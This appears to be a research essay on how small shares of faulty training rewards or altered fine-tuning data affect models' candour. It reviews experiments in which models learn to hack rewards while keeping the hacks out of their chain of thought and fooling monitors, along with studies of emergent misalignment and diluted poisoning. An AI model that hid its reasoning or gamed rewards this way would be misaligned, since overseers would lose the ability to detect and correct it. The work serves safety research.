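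The researchers then combined this reward with a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as hacking. On programming tasks, the penalty alone reduced hacking for about 400 steps, after which the model learned to fool the monitor and went back to hacking. With both the penalty and the informativeness reward, the monitor stayed accurate and the model stopped hacking. On the mathematics problems, hacking never took hold. In the Lean environment, the combination reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the monitor's accuracy held up less well.

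A separate language model judged how completely the final reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor penalty | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor penalty and informativeness | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

On the programming and mathematics tasks, the monitor penalty made the reasoning look more complete but made the monitor less accurate, so a fuller explanation isn't necessarily more honest.

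The informativeness reward has a related weakness. As Anwar and colleagues show, reasoning can be informative about the output without revealing what the monitor is meant to detect, such as cheating. The reward gives equal credit for information about anything in the answer, so a model could in principle earn it by describing harmless details. It could also copy the answer into its reasoning, and the researchers tested whether a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, would do so. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. The share rose to 55.1% when the prompt stated that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. However, a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of attempts, and the average informativeness score did not change much.

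These results show that an opposing reward can protect candour from strong pressure. But both pressures acted on the same tasks throughout training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an opposing reward in one environment would protect the reasoning in another.

OpenAI's work on beneficial traits comes closer to testing a small share of training episodes, but the rest of training may have encouraged the same traits. OpenAI found that its models' scores on these traits had already risen substantially from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. The work therefore provides little evidence about whether a small share can change a model when the rest of training works against it.

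### What varied training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring such pressures. Teun van der Weij led the work with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Shlegeris. Discussion of why traits spread during reinforcement learning relies mostly on qualitative arguments, which they want to replace with quantities that researchers can measure and compare. Such measurements could help test the argument that, if a model carries over what it learns from one environment to another, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

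A rough calculation shows why this might happen. If a million episodes all come from one environment, training reinforces a trick that works only there as often as it reinforces a general strategy. If the episodes are split equally among 50 environments, training reinforces each local trick 20,000 times but still reinforces the general strategy a million times.

Writing out a plan may be a general strategy of this kind. If so, varied training would protect it against a faulty grader in a single environment. But working out what each grader rewards is also a general strategy, and varied training might strengthen it too. A model that did this well could be open in most environments and silent in the one where admissions lower its reward.

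### If the pressures never meet

The toy threshold of 4.8% applies only if the model learns the same habit in every environment. If it learns a separate habit for the affected environment, as might have happened with office work in the Mythos Preview accident, the benefit of candour elsewhere does not offset the penalty there.

In the hint experiment, nothing in the prompt showed which suggestions were right, so the model had to treat them all alike unless it could do the arithmetic. If all the right suggestions had come from one named user and all the wrong ones from another, the model might have learned to copy only the reliable user. The researchers could then have predicted little about the model's behavior from the average accuracy of the hints.

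Most cases probably lie between complete sharing and complete separation. Extending the toy case, suppose that a fraction $c$ of each push carries over between affected and clean environments. The balance now tips at a different share in each:

$$p^*_{\text{affected}} = \frac{0.01\,c}{0.2 + 0.01\,c} \qquad p^*_{\text{clean}} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.2\,c}$$

| Fraction carried over | Share above which silence wins in affected tasks | Share above which silence wins in clean tasks |
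|---|---|---|
| All | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Half | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| A tenth | 0.5% | 33% |
| None | Any share | Never |

If half of each push carries over, an 8% share silences the model in the affected tasks but not in the others, and a 1.5% share silences it in neither. If only a tenth carries over, both shares silence it in the affected tasks but not in the others. Separation therefore limits how far the damage spreads but makes damage more likely in the tasks where the error occurred.

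The amount that carries over surely varies with the habit and the tasks. In Zhang's experiment, for example, the behaviour spread only partly to unfamiliar tasks. The top row of the table applies to an error scattered at random across every environment, because the model has no way to keep the habits separate.

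## How the effect grows with the share of altered examples in fine-tuning

Researchers could plot a dose-response curve by training the same model many times, each time with a larger share of altered examples, and measuring the size of the effect. Each of the three views predicts a different shape for this curve. Repeating a large reinforcement learning run many times is expensive, and the clearest curves so far come from fine-tuning.

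### Three possible shapes

Suppose a share $s$ of the fine-tuning examples show a habit, the rest show its absence, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two kinds. If the model shows the habit with probability $p$, its average training loss is

$$L(p) = -s\ln p - (1-s)\ln(1-p)$$

The training loss is lowest when the probability $p$ that the model shows the habit equals the share $s$ of altered examples. A model trained for long enough on 5% altered examples would therefore show the habit 5% of the time. The plot of $p$ against $s$ is a straight line, as expected if the share determines how often the habit appears.

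The effect grows in a straight line only if the clean examples cover the same situations as the altered ones. If they cover something else, they don't train the model out of the habit, and $p$ rises steeply towards 100% as altered examples accumulate, soon levelling off. In that case, the effect depends on the number of altered examples, and adding clean ones hardly changes it.

If consistency determines the effect, the effect stays flat as the share of altered examples grows, until the rest of training no longer outweighs them, and then rises sharply. The toy case with a threshold of 4.8% showed this pattern.

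What researchers can learn from a curve also depends on how they increase the share of altered examples. If they start with 6,000 clean examples and replace half, they train on 3,000 altered and 3,000 clean ones, but if they keep all 6,000, they need to add 6,000 altered ones to reach the same 50%. At a share of 90%, the first dataset has 5,400 altered examples and the second has 54,000.

Replacing clean examples with altered ones keeps the length of training constant, but a larger effect could come from the extra altered examples or from the loss of clean ones. Adding altered examples keeps all the clean ones but makes training longer. In both designs, the number of altered examples rises with their share, whereas the poisoning experiments varied the two separately. The laboratories' accidents were closest to replacement, because the faulty graders scored episodes that would otherwise have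 been clean.

### A threshold in the answers, but not inside the model

Many of the available curves measure emergent misalignment, which a team led by Jan Betley described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The change was in the model's answers rather than its reasoning, but it too was general and came from narrow training.

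Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI with other kinds of bad advice. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from one subject at a time, varied how many were wrong while keeping the total fixed, and scored the model's answers to 44 test questions. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, while 25% was enough with subtly wrong health advice.

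Neither curve is a straight line, since the misalignment score was zero at low shares, but the model had already changed internally. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret, and found one that responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature was substantially more active after training with only 5% wrong examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. A flat stretch in a curve may therefore mean that the change is still too small to affect the answers, rather than that the clean examples have cancelled it.

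### When clean data only hides the effect

A test can also miss the effect because it uses the wrong prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in proportions from 0% to 100%. They asked each model eight open questions, 100 times each in the standard form and 100 times each with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

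On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mix up to 90% insecure code, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. With the Python instruction, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased the rate only from 22.3% to 25.0% for GPT-4o, but from 31.2% to 43.3% for GPT-4.1.

The same models thus produced one curve that stayed flat almost to the end and another that rose early and then levelled off. This is probably because the conversations contained little code, so nearly all the examples that looked like programming tasks were altered, whatever the overall share. The same effect protects a backdoor from dilution. If this explanation is right, the share of altered examples within each kind of situation matters more than their share of the whole dataset.

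The effect was also hidden when the altered and clean examples were much more alike. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one whose message didn't mention fishing. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less cleanly, giving some misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the sea even at a share of 10%.

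The averages also don't show that, in the experiment with insecure code, the rate for some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check whether this was noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and concluded that it was not.

### When a little clean data removes most of it

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the effect of dilution alone by keeping the number of altered examples at 5,400 and adding clean ones. After training only on the altered examples, which contained bad legal advice, the open model Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to 25.3% of general questions. Adding 54 clean examples cut this to 12.4%, and adding 270 cut it to 2.3%, even though altered examples still made up 95% of the data.

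The number of altered examples stayed the same and their share fell by only five percentage points, so neither explains such a steep drop. The clean examples were answers to harmless requests on many subjects, so they directly contradicted the general misbehaviour. They did little to counter the bad legal advice, which the model still gave 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.7% before. Of the fine-tuning results, this is the best evidence that consistency matters, because a few clean examples had a large effect only on the behaviour they contradicted.

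Each of these figures comes from a single run. A rise in incoherent answers, which the test does not count as misaligned, can't explain the drop in misalignment. The incoherence rate fell from 22.7% to 14.5% with 54 clean examples and to 20.0% with 270, and rose above its starting level only with 1,080 or more. With 270 clean examples written by the original model, misalignment fell to 2.5% and incoherence also fell. The smallest set of clean examples had less effect on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Its misalignment rate fell from 40.8% to 29.6% with 54 clean examples and to 3.2% with 270.

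The general questions didn't mention the law, so a legal cue might still have brought the misbehaviour back. The order of training may matter as much as the share of altered examples, because clean training afterwards may remove the misbehaviour more thoroughly than mixing in clean data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 clean conversations and then gave it the Python instruction. It gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 22.3% when clean data had made up 80% of a mixed training set.

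### Small doses of dishonesty

Adding altered examples to a fixed clean set shows the effect of a little bad data in an ordinary dataset. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added bad medical advice to a standard set of about 10,000 instructions. They tested whether the fine-tuned models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for example to sell a product. With 1% bad advice, honesty scores were 25% lower than the original model's for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% lower for Llama-3.1-8B.

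Another test counted cases in which the model's reasoning was truthful but its final answer was not. Qwen's rate was 18.9% after training on clean data alone, 22.8% with 2% bad advice, 25.0% with 5% and 26.3% with 20%, so more than four fifths of the increase had occurred by 5%. But the percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, which would make the whole increase about 13 answers. The original model's rate was 21.7%, higher than after training on clean data. Llama's rate fluctuated, rising clearly only at 30% bad advice and falling again at 50%.

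Hu and colleagues also trained Llama on conversations with simulated users, who treated it as their therapist and rated its replies. Some of the users were biased towards a harmful course of action, such as going back to drinking. The training set was the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. The model's deception rate rose unevenly but roughly linearly with the share of biased users, from 27.9% with none to 36.5% when all of them were biased. Biased and ordinary users brought the same kinds of problem to the model, so the simple loss calculation would predict a straight line.

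| Experiment | How the dose varied | Dose | Effect at each dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, GPT-4o, code | Replacement, 6,000 examples in all | 5%; 75% | Internal feature rises but no misaligned answers; mild misalignment |
| The same, health advice | Replacement, 6,000 examples in all | 5%; 25% | Internal feature rises but no misaligned answers; mild misalignment |
| Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o, standard questions | Insecure code mixed with conversations | 20%; 90% | Under 0.4% misaligned at both |
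| The same, with the Python instruction | Insecure code mixed with conversations | 20%; 90% | 22.3%; 25.0% misaligned |
| Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1, with the Python instruction | Insecure code mixed with conversations | 20%; 90% | 31.2%; 43.3% misaligned |
| Kaczér and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, legal advice | Clean data added to 5,400 altered examples | 67%; 83%; 95%; 99%; 100% | 0.6%; 0.7%; 2.3%; 12.4%; 25.3% misaligned |
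| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, medical advice | Altered data added to about 10,000 clean examples | 0%; 2%; 5%; 10%; 20% of the clean data | 18.9%; 22.8%; 25.0%; 26.1%; 26.3% deceptive |
| The same, Llama-3.1-8B | Altered data added to about 10,000 clean examples | 0%; 5%; 10%; 20%; 30%; 50% of the clean data | 25.7%; 21.1%; 26.0%; 23.5%; 30.6%; 26.7% deceptive |
| The same, Llama-3.1-8B with simulated users | Share of biased users | 0%; 10%; 20%; 50%; 100% | 27.9%; 30.5%; 28.8%; 33.5%; 36.5% deceptive |

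The shapes of these curves are more informative than comparing rates between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if a judge scores its coherence above one cut-off and its alignment below another, and explains that the rate depends on both choices. OpenAI's test was stricter than Betley's. Studies can also calculate percentages of data differently. When the number of clean examples added is half the number of altered ones, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the mix as one third clean, whereas Kaczér and colleagues call it 50%.

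Low rates of misaligned answers also need to be compared with a baseline. *Position* (2026) found that 4.5% and 5.9% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on two datasets with no malicious content. Kaczér and colleagues found only 4.0% after fine-tuning on a dataset made up entirely of insecure code.

The effect also depends on how long training lasts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. The models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance.

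### Drawing out a habit the model already has

Other researchers have used very little data to change how models reason. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 reasoning examples from a pool of 59,000. *LIMO* (2025) also used a small set and described the result as activating abilities the model already had.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with rewards on a single mathematics problem. Its score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. But the model attempted the problem 1,024 times in every step and kept improving for more than a thousand steps, so training on this one example involved over a million episodes.

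Several of their results suggest that the training drew out habits the model already had. Some of the improvement came from putting answers in the right format. Rewarding the model only for varied output, not for correct answers, raised its score to 63.4%. A different single problem raised the Qwen model's score by 38 points, but raised that of another model, Llama-3.2-3B, by just five. Late in training, the Qwen model used the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" more often in its reasoning, but it had used them before training too. They became slightly less common when it was trained on the 1,209 problems.

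After about 1,400 training steps on one of the problems, the model began to surround its correct solution with unintelligible text in several languages. Its reasoning on the test problems remained readable even after this very large amount of training.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reported that training on a single specially designed problem improved reasoning in several sciences more than training on larger datasets did. The structure of the problem and the skills it required seemed to matter more than the amount of data.

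Emergent misalignment also seems to build on something the model learned before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning amplified features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had not been fine-tuned on the harmful data.

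### From supplied text to rewards

Strengthening a habit the model already has takes a smaller share of altered examples than creating a new one, because the model starts closer to the target behavior. Whether the habit already exists matters much more when training with rewards than when fine-tuning, because a reward can only reinforce what the model already produces.

Let $p$ again be the probability of the habit, $\eta$ the size of a training step and $\Delta$ the extra reward that the habit earns. With a plain policy gradient, the log-odds of the habit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise on average by

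$$\eta\,(1-p)\ \text{per fine-tuning example} \qquad \eta\,\Delta\,p\,(1-p)\ \text{per episode}$$

The extra factor of $p$ is the chance that the model produces the habit. The table gives the number of altered examples or episodes needed to bring the habit to 50%, assuming no clean data and using the invented values $\eta = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 1$.

| Frequency at the start | Fine-tuning examples | Episodes |
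|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 790 | 101,000 |
| 0.001% | 1,250 | 10 million |

If a habit is 10,000 times rarer to begin with, fine-tuning needs four times the dose, while reinforcement learning needs about 7,500 times the dose. Silence about shortcuts belongs near the top of the table, with the more common habits, because Google's model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start of the run. Fine-tuning is a reasonable stand-in for reinforcement learning pressure on a habit that common, but it would greatly exaggerate the risk for something the model almost never does, such as reasoning in a private code.

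OpenAI's experiments support the idea that a model's starting point matters more when it learns from rewards than when it learns from written examples. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers in four subjects, and it became broadly misaligned, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. A version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary one, but fine-tuning GPT-4o with and without safety training showed no such difference. Rewarding bad answers also made o3-mini's reasoning more revealing, because the model sometimes described itself in its chain of thought as taking on a "bad boy" persona.

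Fine-tuning a model on its own text falls between fine-tuning it on outside text and training it with rewards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they tested it with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had written the training answers itself, and to 21.6% if another model had written them. In a related test, DeepSeek-V3.1 was also less misaligned after training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B was not. Fine-tuning on outside text may therefore overstate the effect of training with rewards, though not for every model.

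As with poisoning, every altered example in these experiments teaches the same lesson. A faulty grader's scores may be less consistent, so 5% of episodes being affected could have a much weaker effect than 5% bad advice. The fine-tuning curves therefore can't be used to find the share at which reasoning pressure becomes harmful. They are more useful as a guide to how the effect grows with the share, and they suggest that the result depends on whether the clean data covers the same situations as the altered data.

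### A sweep for reasoning pressure

None of these experiments varied the share of episodes in which a grader penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. A direct test could vary that share on programming tasks where researchers can detect cheating without reading the chain of thought, as in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. In those episodes, the faulty grader would lower the score when the model admitted to cheating. Researchers would then measure the share of cheating cases that the model didn't mention.

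Three runs would separate the effect of share from that of count. Run A would have 10,000 affected episodes out of 200,000 (5%), run B 10,000 out of 800,000 (1.25%), and run C 2,500 out of 200,000 (also 1.25%). If the effect depends on count, A and B should change equally and C should change less. If it depends on share, B and C should change equally and A should change more. Each run would need a matching control run in which no grader saw the reasoning, because B trains for four times as long, which might by itself teach the model to cheat more often or less openly.

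To test consistency, the researchers would repeat the three runs with clean tasks in which writing out the whole plan helps the model succeed, and again with clean tasks in which it makes no difference. If consistency determines the effect, the faulty grader should do much less damage when writing out the plan helps. Further runs with shares from 0.1% to 100% would show how the effect changes with the share. Some of these runs would confine the faulty grader to one environment, and others would scatter it across all of them. The tests would have to include tasks that resemble the affected ones, or they could miss the change as Dubiński and colleagues' standard questions did.

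Distinguishing an 11% rate of unmentioned hacks from a 14% rate would require about 1,900 hacks from each model. The researchers would also need to repeat every run with several random seeds, since the rates from two runs that differ only in their seed could easily be three percentage points apart.

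## Whether a habit learned in some tasks spreads to the rest

The faulty reward code in Mythos Preview's training exposed the model's reasoning in computer use, office tasks and a small set of STEM tasks. If the model became less candid only in those kinds of tasks, Anthropic could still rely on its reasoning elsewhere. But if it became less candid in general, an error in a few training environments weakened monitoring across all the model's work.

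Whether the habit spreads depends on what the model learned. It may have learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning in every task, or only when it sees certain cues, such as a screenshot or the standard wording of one environment's instructions. The toy thresholds for silence used a fraction $c$, the part of each push that carries over from one environment to another. $c$ is near 1 for a habit shared across tasks and near 0 for one that depends on cues.

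### What makes a habit travel

A model uses the same parameters to reason in every task, which makes a habit learned in some tasks more likely to spread to others. Training that makes an admission less likely in a spreadsheet task, for example, changes parameters that the model also uses for programming. Emergent misalignment is a well-known case of this, and OpenAI found it under reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning.

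A toy model shows how distinctive prompts can limit the spread. Suppose the log-odds that the model admits a shortcut are a sum of weights, one for each feature of the task that the model recognises. Environments A and B have $k$ features in common, and each has $m$ features of its own. A faulty grader in A lowers every weight in use there by a small amount $\delta$. The log-odds fall by $(k+m)\delta$ in A and by $k\delta$ in B, so the fraction carried over is

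$$c = \frac{k}{k+m}$$

Two programming environments with the same tools and instructions might share nine out of ten features, giving a $c$ of 0.9. Filling in a form with mouse clicks and proving a theorem might share only one in ten.

Nothing in this calculation rewards the model for telling the environments apart. If silence costs nothing in B, the model simply ends up quieter in both. Now suppose candour earns a reward in B, and training there raises the weights by the same $\delta$. The changes to the shared features cancel. The log-odds end up $m\delta$ lower in A and $m\delta$ higher in B, so the model is silent in one and open in the other. Opposing pressure therefore protects candour in clean tasks, but it also turns a shared habit into a conditional one. (If A and B had no features of their own, the two pressures would just cancel.)

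The model also has to tell the tasks apart, which should be easy if it already represents the difference between, say, office work and mathematics.

### Silence on tasks the model never trained on

An experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, tested whether silence about reward hacking carries over to new tasks. The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with leaked information in a tagged block, which the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to ignore. Training rewarded answers that used the leak anyway.

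The leak took a different form in each set. One set leaked a grader's incorrect scores, and another leaked the user's opinion. A set of coding questions leaked a few narrow test cases that an incorrect function would pass. In the remaining set, a morally corrupt option benefited the user.

Each run trained on three of the four sets, plus 800 ordinary general-knowledge questions, and kept the fourth set for testing. The researchers held out each set in turn and used four random seeds. During training, another language model read the chain of thought and lowered the reward when the reasoning revealed the hack. The researchers also tested the models on medical questions in which a user states a false and dangerous belief, and no run trained on these questions.

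On the training tasks, the models took the leaked answer almost every time, and a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The models also kept hacking on the held-out set and the medical questions, and the monitor's detection rate stayed near zero, although no grader had ever penalised them for discussing those tasks.

In other runs, the penalty applied only to a summary the model wrote for the user after reasoning. No grader saw the chain of thought, yet the reasoning also stopped revealing the hacks, both on the held-out set and on the medical questions. In one example, the model chose the essential oils the user favoured over the correct first aid for a burn. Spillover from graded outputs can therefore reach tasks outside training too. The summary penalty was stricter than the penalty on the reasoning, so these runs don't show which kind of grading spreads more.

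The researchers note that their graphs show "the clearest examples of undesirable generalisation chosen from four runs". Typical runs presumably showed less, so the near-zero detection rates are better read as possible outcomes than as averages. The spread was also weaker when the researchers removed the tags and worked the leaked information into the question as ordinary prose. In that setup, Qwen3-8B's silence carried over to the held-out coding questions and the held-out leaked scores, but not to the users' opinions, and results for the morally corrupt options varied between runs. Some of what the models learned seems to have depended on the tags.

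The set-up also favoured spread. The tasks shared a format and a kind of temptation, so in the toy model they would have a large $k$. The penalty applied throughout the hacking tasks, and the ordinary questions contained no leak, so the model could not be rewarded there for admitting that it had used one. The models also didn't need written reasoning to find the leaked answer. The experiment shows that silence about a leak can spread between similar tasks when nothing opposes it, but an error in 8% of a varied training run is a much weaker test of the habit.

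Some of the silence may not have come from the penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. For example, one prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. No grader penalised the reasoning or any explanation of it. A monitor still flagged only 18% of the hacks on average, and in their reasoning on the word-limit task, the models mostly still discussed how to stay within the limit.

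Models can thus stop mentioning a hack merely because training rewards the hack, as Anwar and colleagues also found. Without a comparison run that lacks the penalty, researchers can't attribute silence on new tasks to the penalty. The same problem would arise with a commercial model whose reasoning was uninformative in a clean environment. The silence might have spread from the environments with exposed reasoning or arisen in the clean environment itself.

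### How goblins got into ordinary answers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit through several generations of the company's commercial models. The habit was in output style rather than reasoning, but it developed in full-scale training. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%.

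The increase became more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, and OpenAI had trained the models with a reward for adopting it. OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score the answers containing these words higher, which nobody had intended.

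During training, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned "goblin" with and without the Nerdy personality prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. This suggests that the habit spread beyond the prompt, although it was much more common in Nerdy responses. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

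These findings are compatible. Suppose 1 ordinary response in 10,000 mentions a goblin, and so 78 Nerdy responses in 10,000 do. If both rates double, the Nerdy rate rises by 78 per 10,000 and the ordinary rate by only 1. For a rare behaviour, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal changes in log-odds, so $c$ would be close to 1. The large gap between the two rates would exist because the Nerdy prompt invited such language, not because the model had learned to confine the habit to that prompt.

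Spread would be easier to see in a habit that starts out common. At the start of Google's accidental training run, the model mentioned about 89% of its hacks. If a penalty cut that rate to 64% in one environment, and the change in log-odds carried over fully to another environment with the same starting rate, the rate there would also fall to 64%.

OpenAI's 2.5% is a share of use. OpenAI doesn't report what share of training episodes carried the Nerdy reward, so the case doesn't show how small a share is enough. The evidence for spread is a comparison over time, and some other reward could have made the creatures more common both with and without the prompt. Only repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would rule that out. OpenAI itself concludes that the broader habit came from the Nerdy training.

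The habit could also spread through fine-tuning data. The reward made creature words more common in the model's attempts, and OpenAI used some of those attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. This made the model still more likely to use the words, including in its next batch of attempts. In this loop, a habit can lose its connection to the original cue, because fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the words in whatever context the examples contain. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

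OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, not to mention them. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may also have trained with the faulty reward, and the increase can't be attributed to the inherited examples alone.

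Filtering is less promising for a habit of leaving things out. OpenAI could search for "goblin", but there is no such word to search for when a model fails to mention a shortcut. Filtering can fail even for more visible traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had acquired from fine-tuning on another model's text, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The remaining examples from the original model seem to have passed the trait on, and the researchers still don't know which features of the data were responsible.

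### Five per cent of training, in one subject

In OpenAI's work on beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. For 95% of the training, both received the same standard mixture of tasks. In the remaining 5%, one model received more of that mixture, while the other received realistic conversations with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Across 53 outside tests, the model given the conversations scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

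Those conversations covered many subjects, so the researchers also trained another model with only health conversations in the 5%. They tested it outside health, where it beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests. Fourteen improvements and one decline were significant, and the average gain was 11.3 points. In a shorter account of the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues say the result initially surprised them.

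| Test outside health (higher is better) | Comparison model | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the multi-subject conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas it had on seven with the original rewards. This resembles an accident in one important way, because only the scoring in 5% of training changed and the tasks stayed the same, yet the model's behaviour changed in subjects far from those tasks.

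The 5% lies between the 1.5% of episodes in GPT-5.4 Thinking's accident and the 8% in Mythos Preview's, but the result can't be used to predict the effect of either, because OpenAI designed these rewards to teach a behaviour and the trained traits were broad. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that telling a patient the truth and refusing to cheat on a coding test may draw on the same general tendency. Leaving an admission out of one's reasoning could be a narrower habit or part of a general tendency towards concealment. Monitorability tests showed no decline, but this training never penalised candour.

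Some of the improvement may come from caution. The trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model. Caution can't account for all of it, since the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when neither model refused.

When Samyani and Jozdien repeated the work with open models, GPT-OSS-20B's gains beyond its training subjects extended to outside alignment tests. The model also became more resistant to prompts that asked it to adopt a harmful persona. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small showed much weaker results. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. If they are right, the weak results are little evidence about whether habits spread, because those models learned little that could spread.

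### Habits that stayed with their cues

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI found a clearer difference between model families after similar training. It fine-tuned models on some ways of exploiting flawed checkers for coding problems, then tested them on other exploits. Qwen models hacked more on the new exploits only if the prompt explicitly asked them to, while GPT-OSS models hacked more whether or not it asked.

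GPT-OSS was also the family in which beneficial traits spread well. Perhaps its models have a more consistent character across contexts, but two results are too few to establish this. Habits can spread in the Qwen family too, as its silent models in the leaked-information experiment show.

Clean data can strengthen the connection between a habit and its cue. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on examples of reward hacking in which the prompt set passing the grading script as the only goal. Developers sometimes use such a prompt, called an inoculation prompt, to keep bad behaviour in the training data from spreading to ordinary use. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt about 7% of the time, much as it had before fine-tuning. When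 the researchers added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that reward hacking made up only 20% of the data, that rate rose to 16%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt did not change.

Clarke and colleagues explain the rise with a simple regression model. When every example contains both the task and the cue, nothing in the data ties the behaviour to the cue rather than the task. Clean examples of the task without the cue provide that link to the cue. The toy model of $k$ shared features and $m$ distinctive ones gives a similar result, because opposing pressure cancels the changes to the shared features but not to the distinctive ones.

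*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a test of this explanation. In one experiment, the trait was speaking German and the cue was a name in the prompt. Removing the names from all the examples stopped the model from learning the trait. Gemma-3-4b-it could also learn the trait without any contrast, from 50,000 altered examples alone. More clean data weakened the effect once a batch contained fewer than one altered example on average. The models were small and the datasets specially built, so the finding is best taken as a warning that clean data can strengthen a conditional habit as well as hide it.

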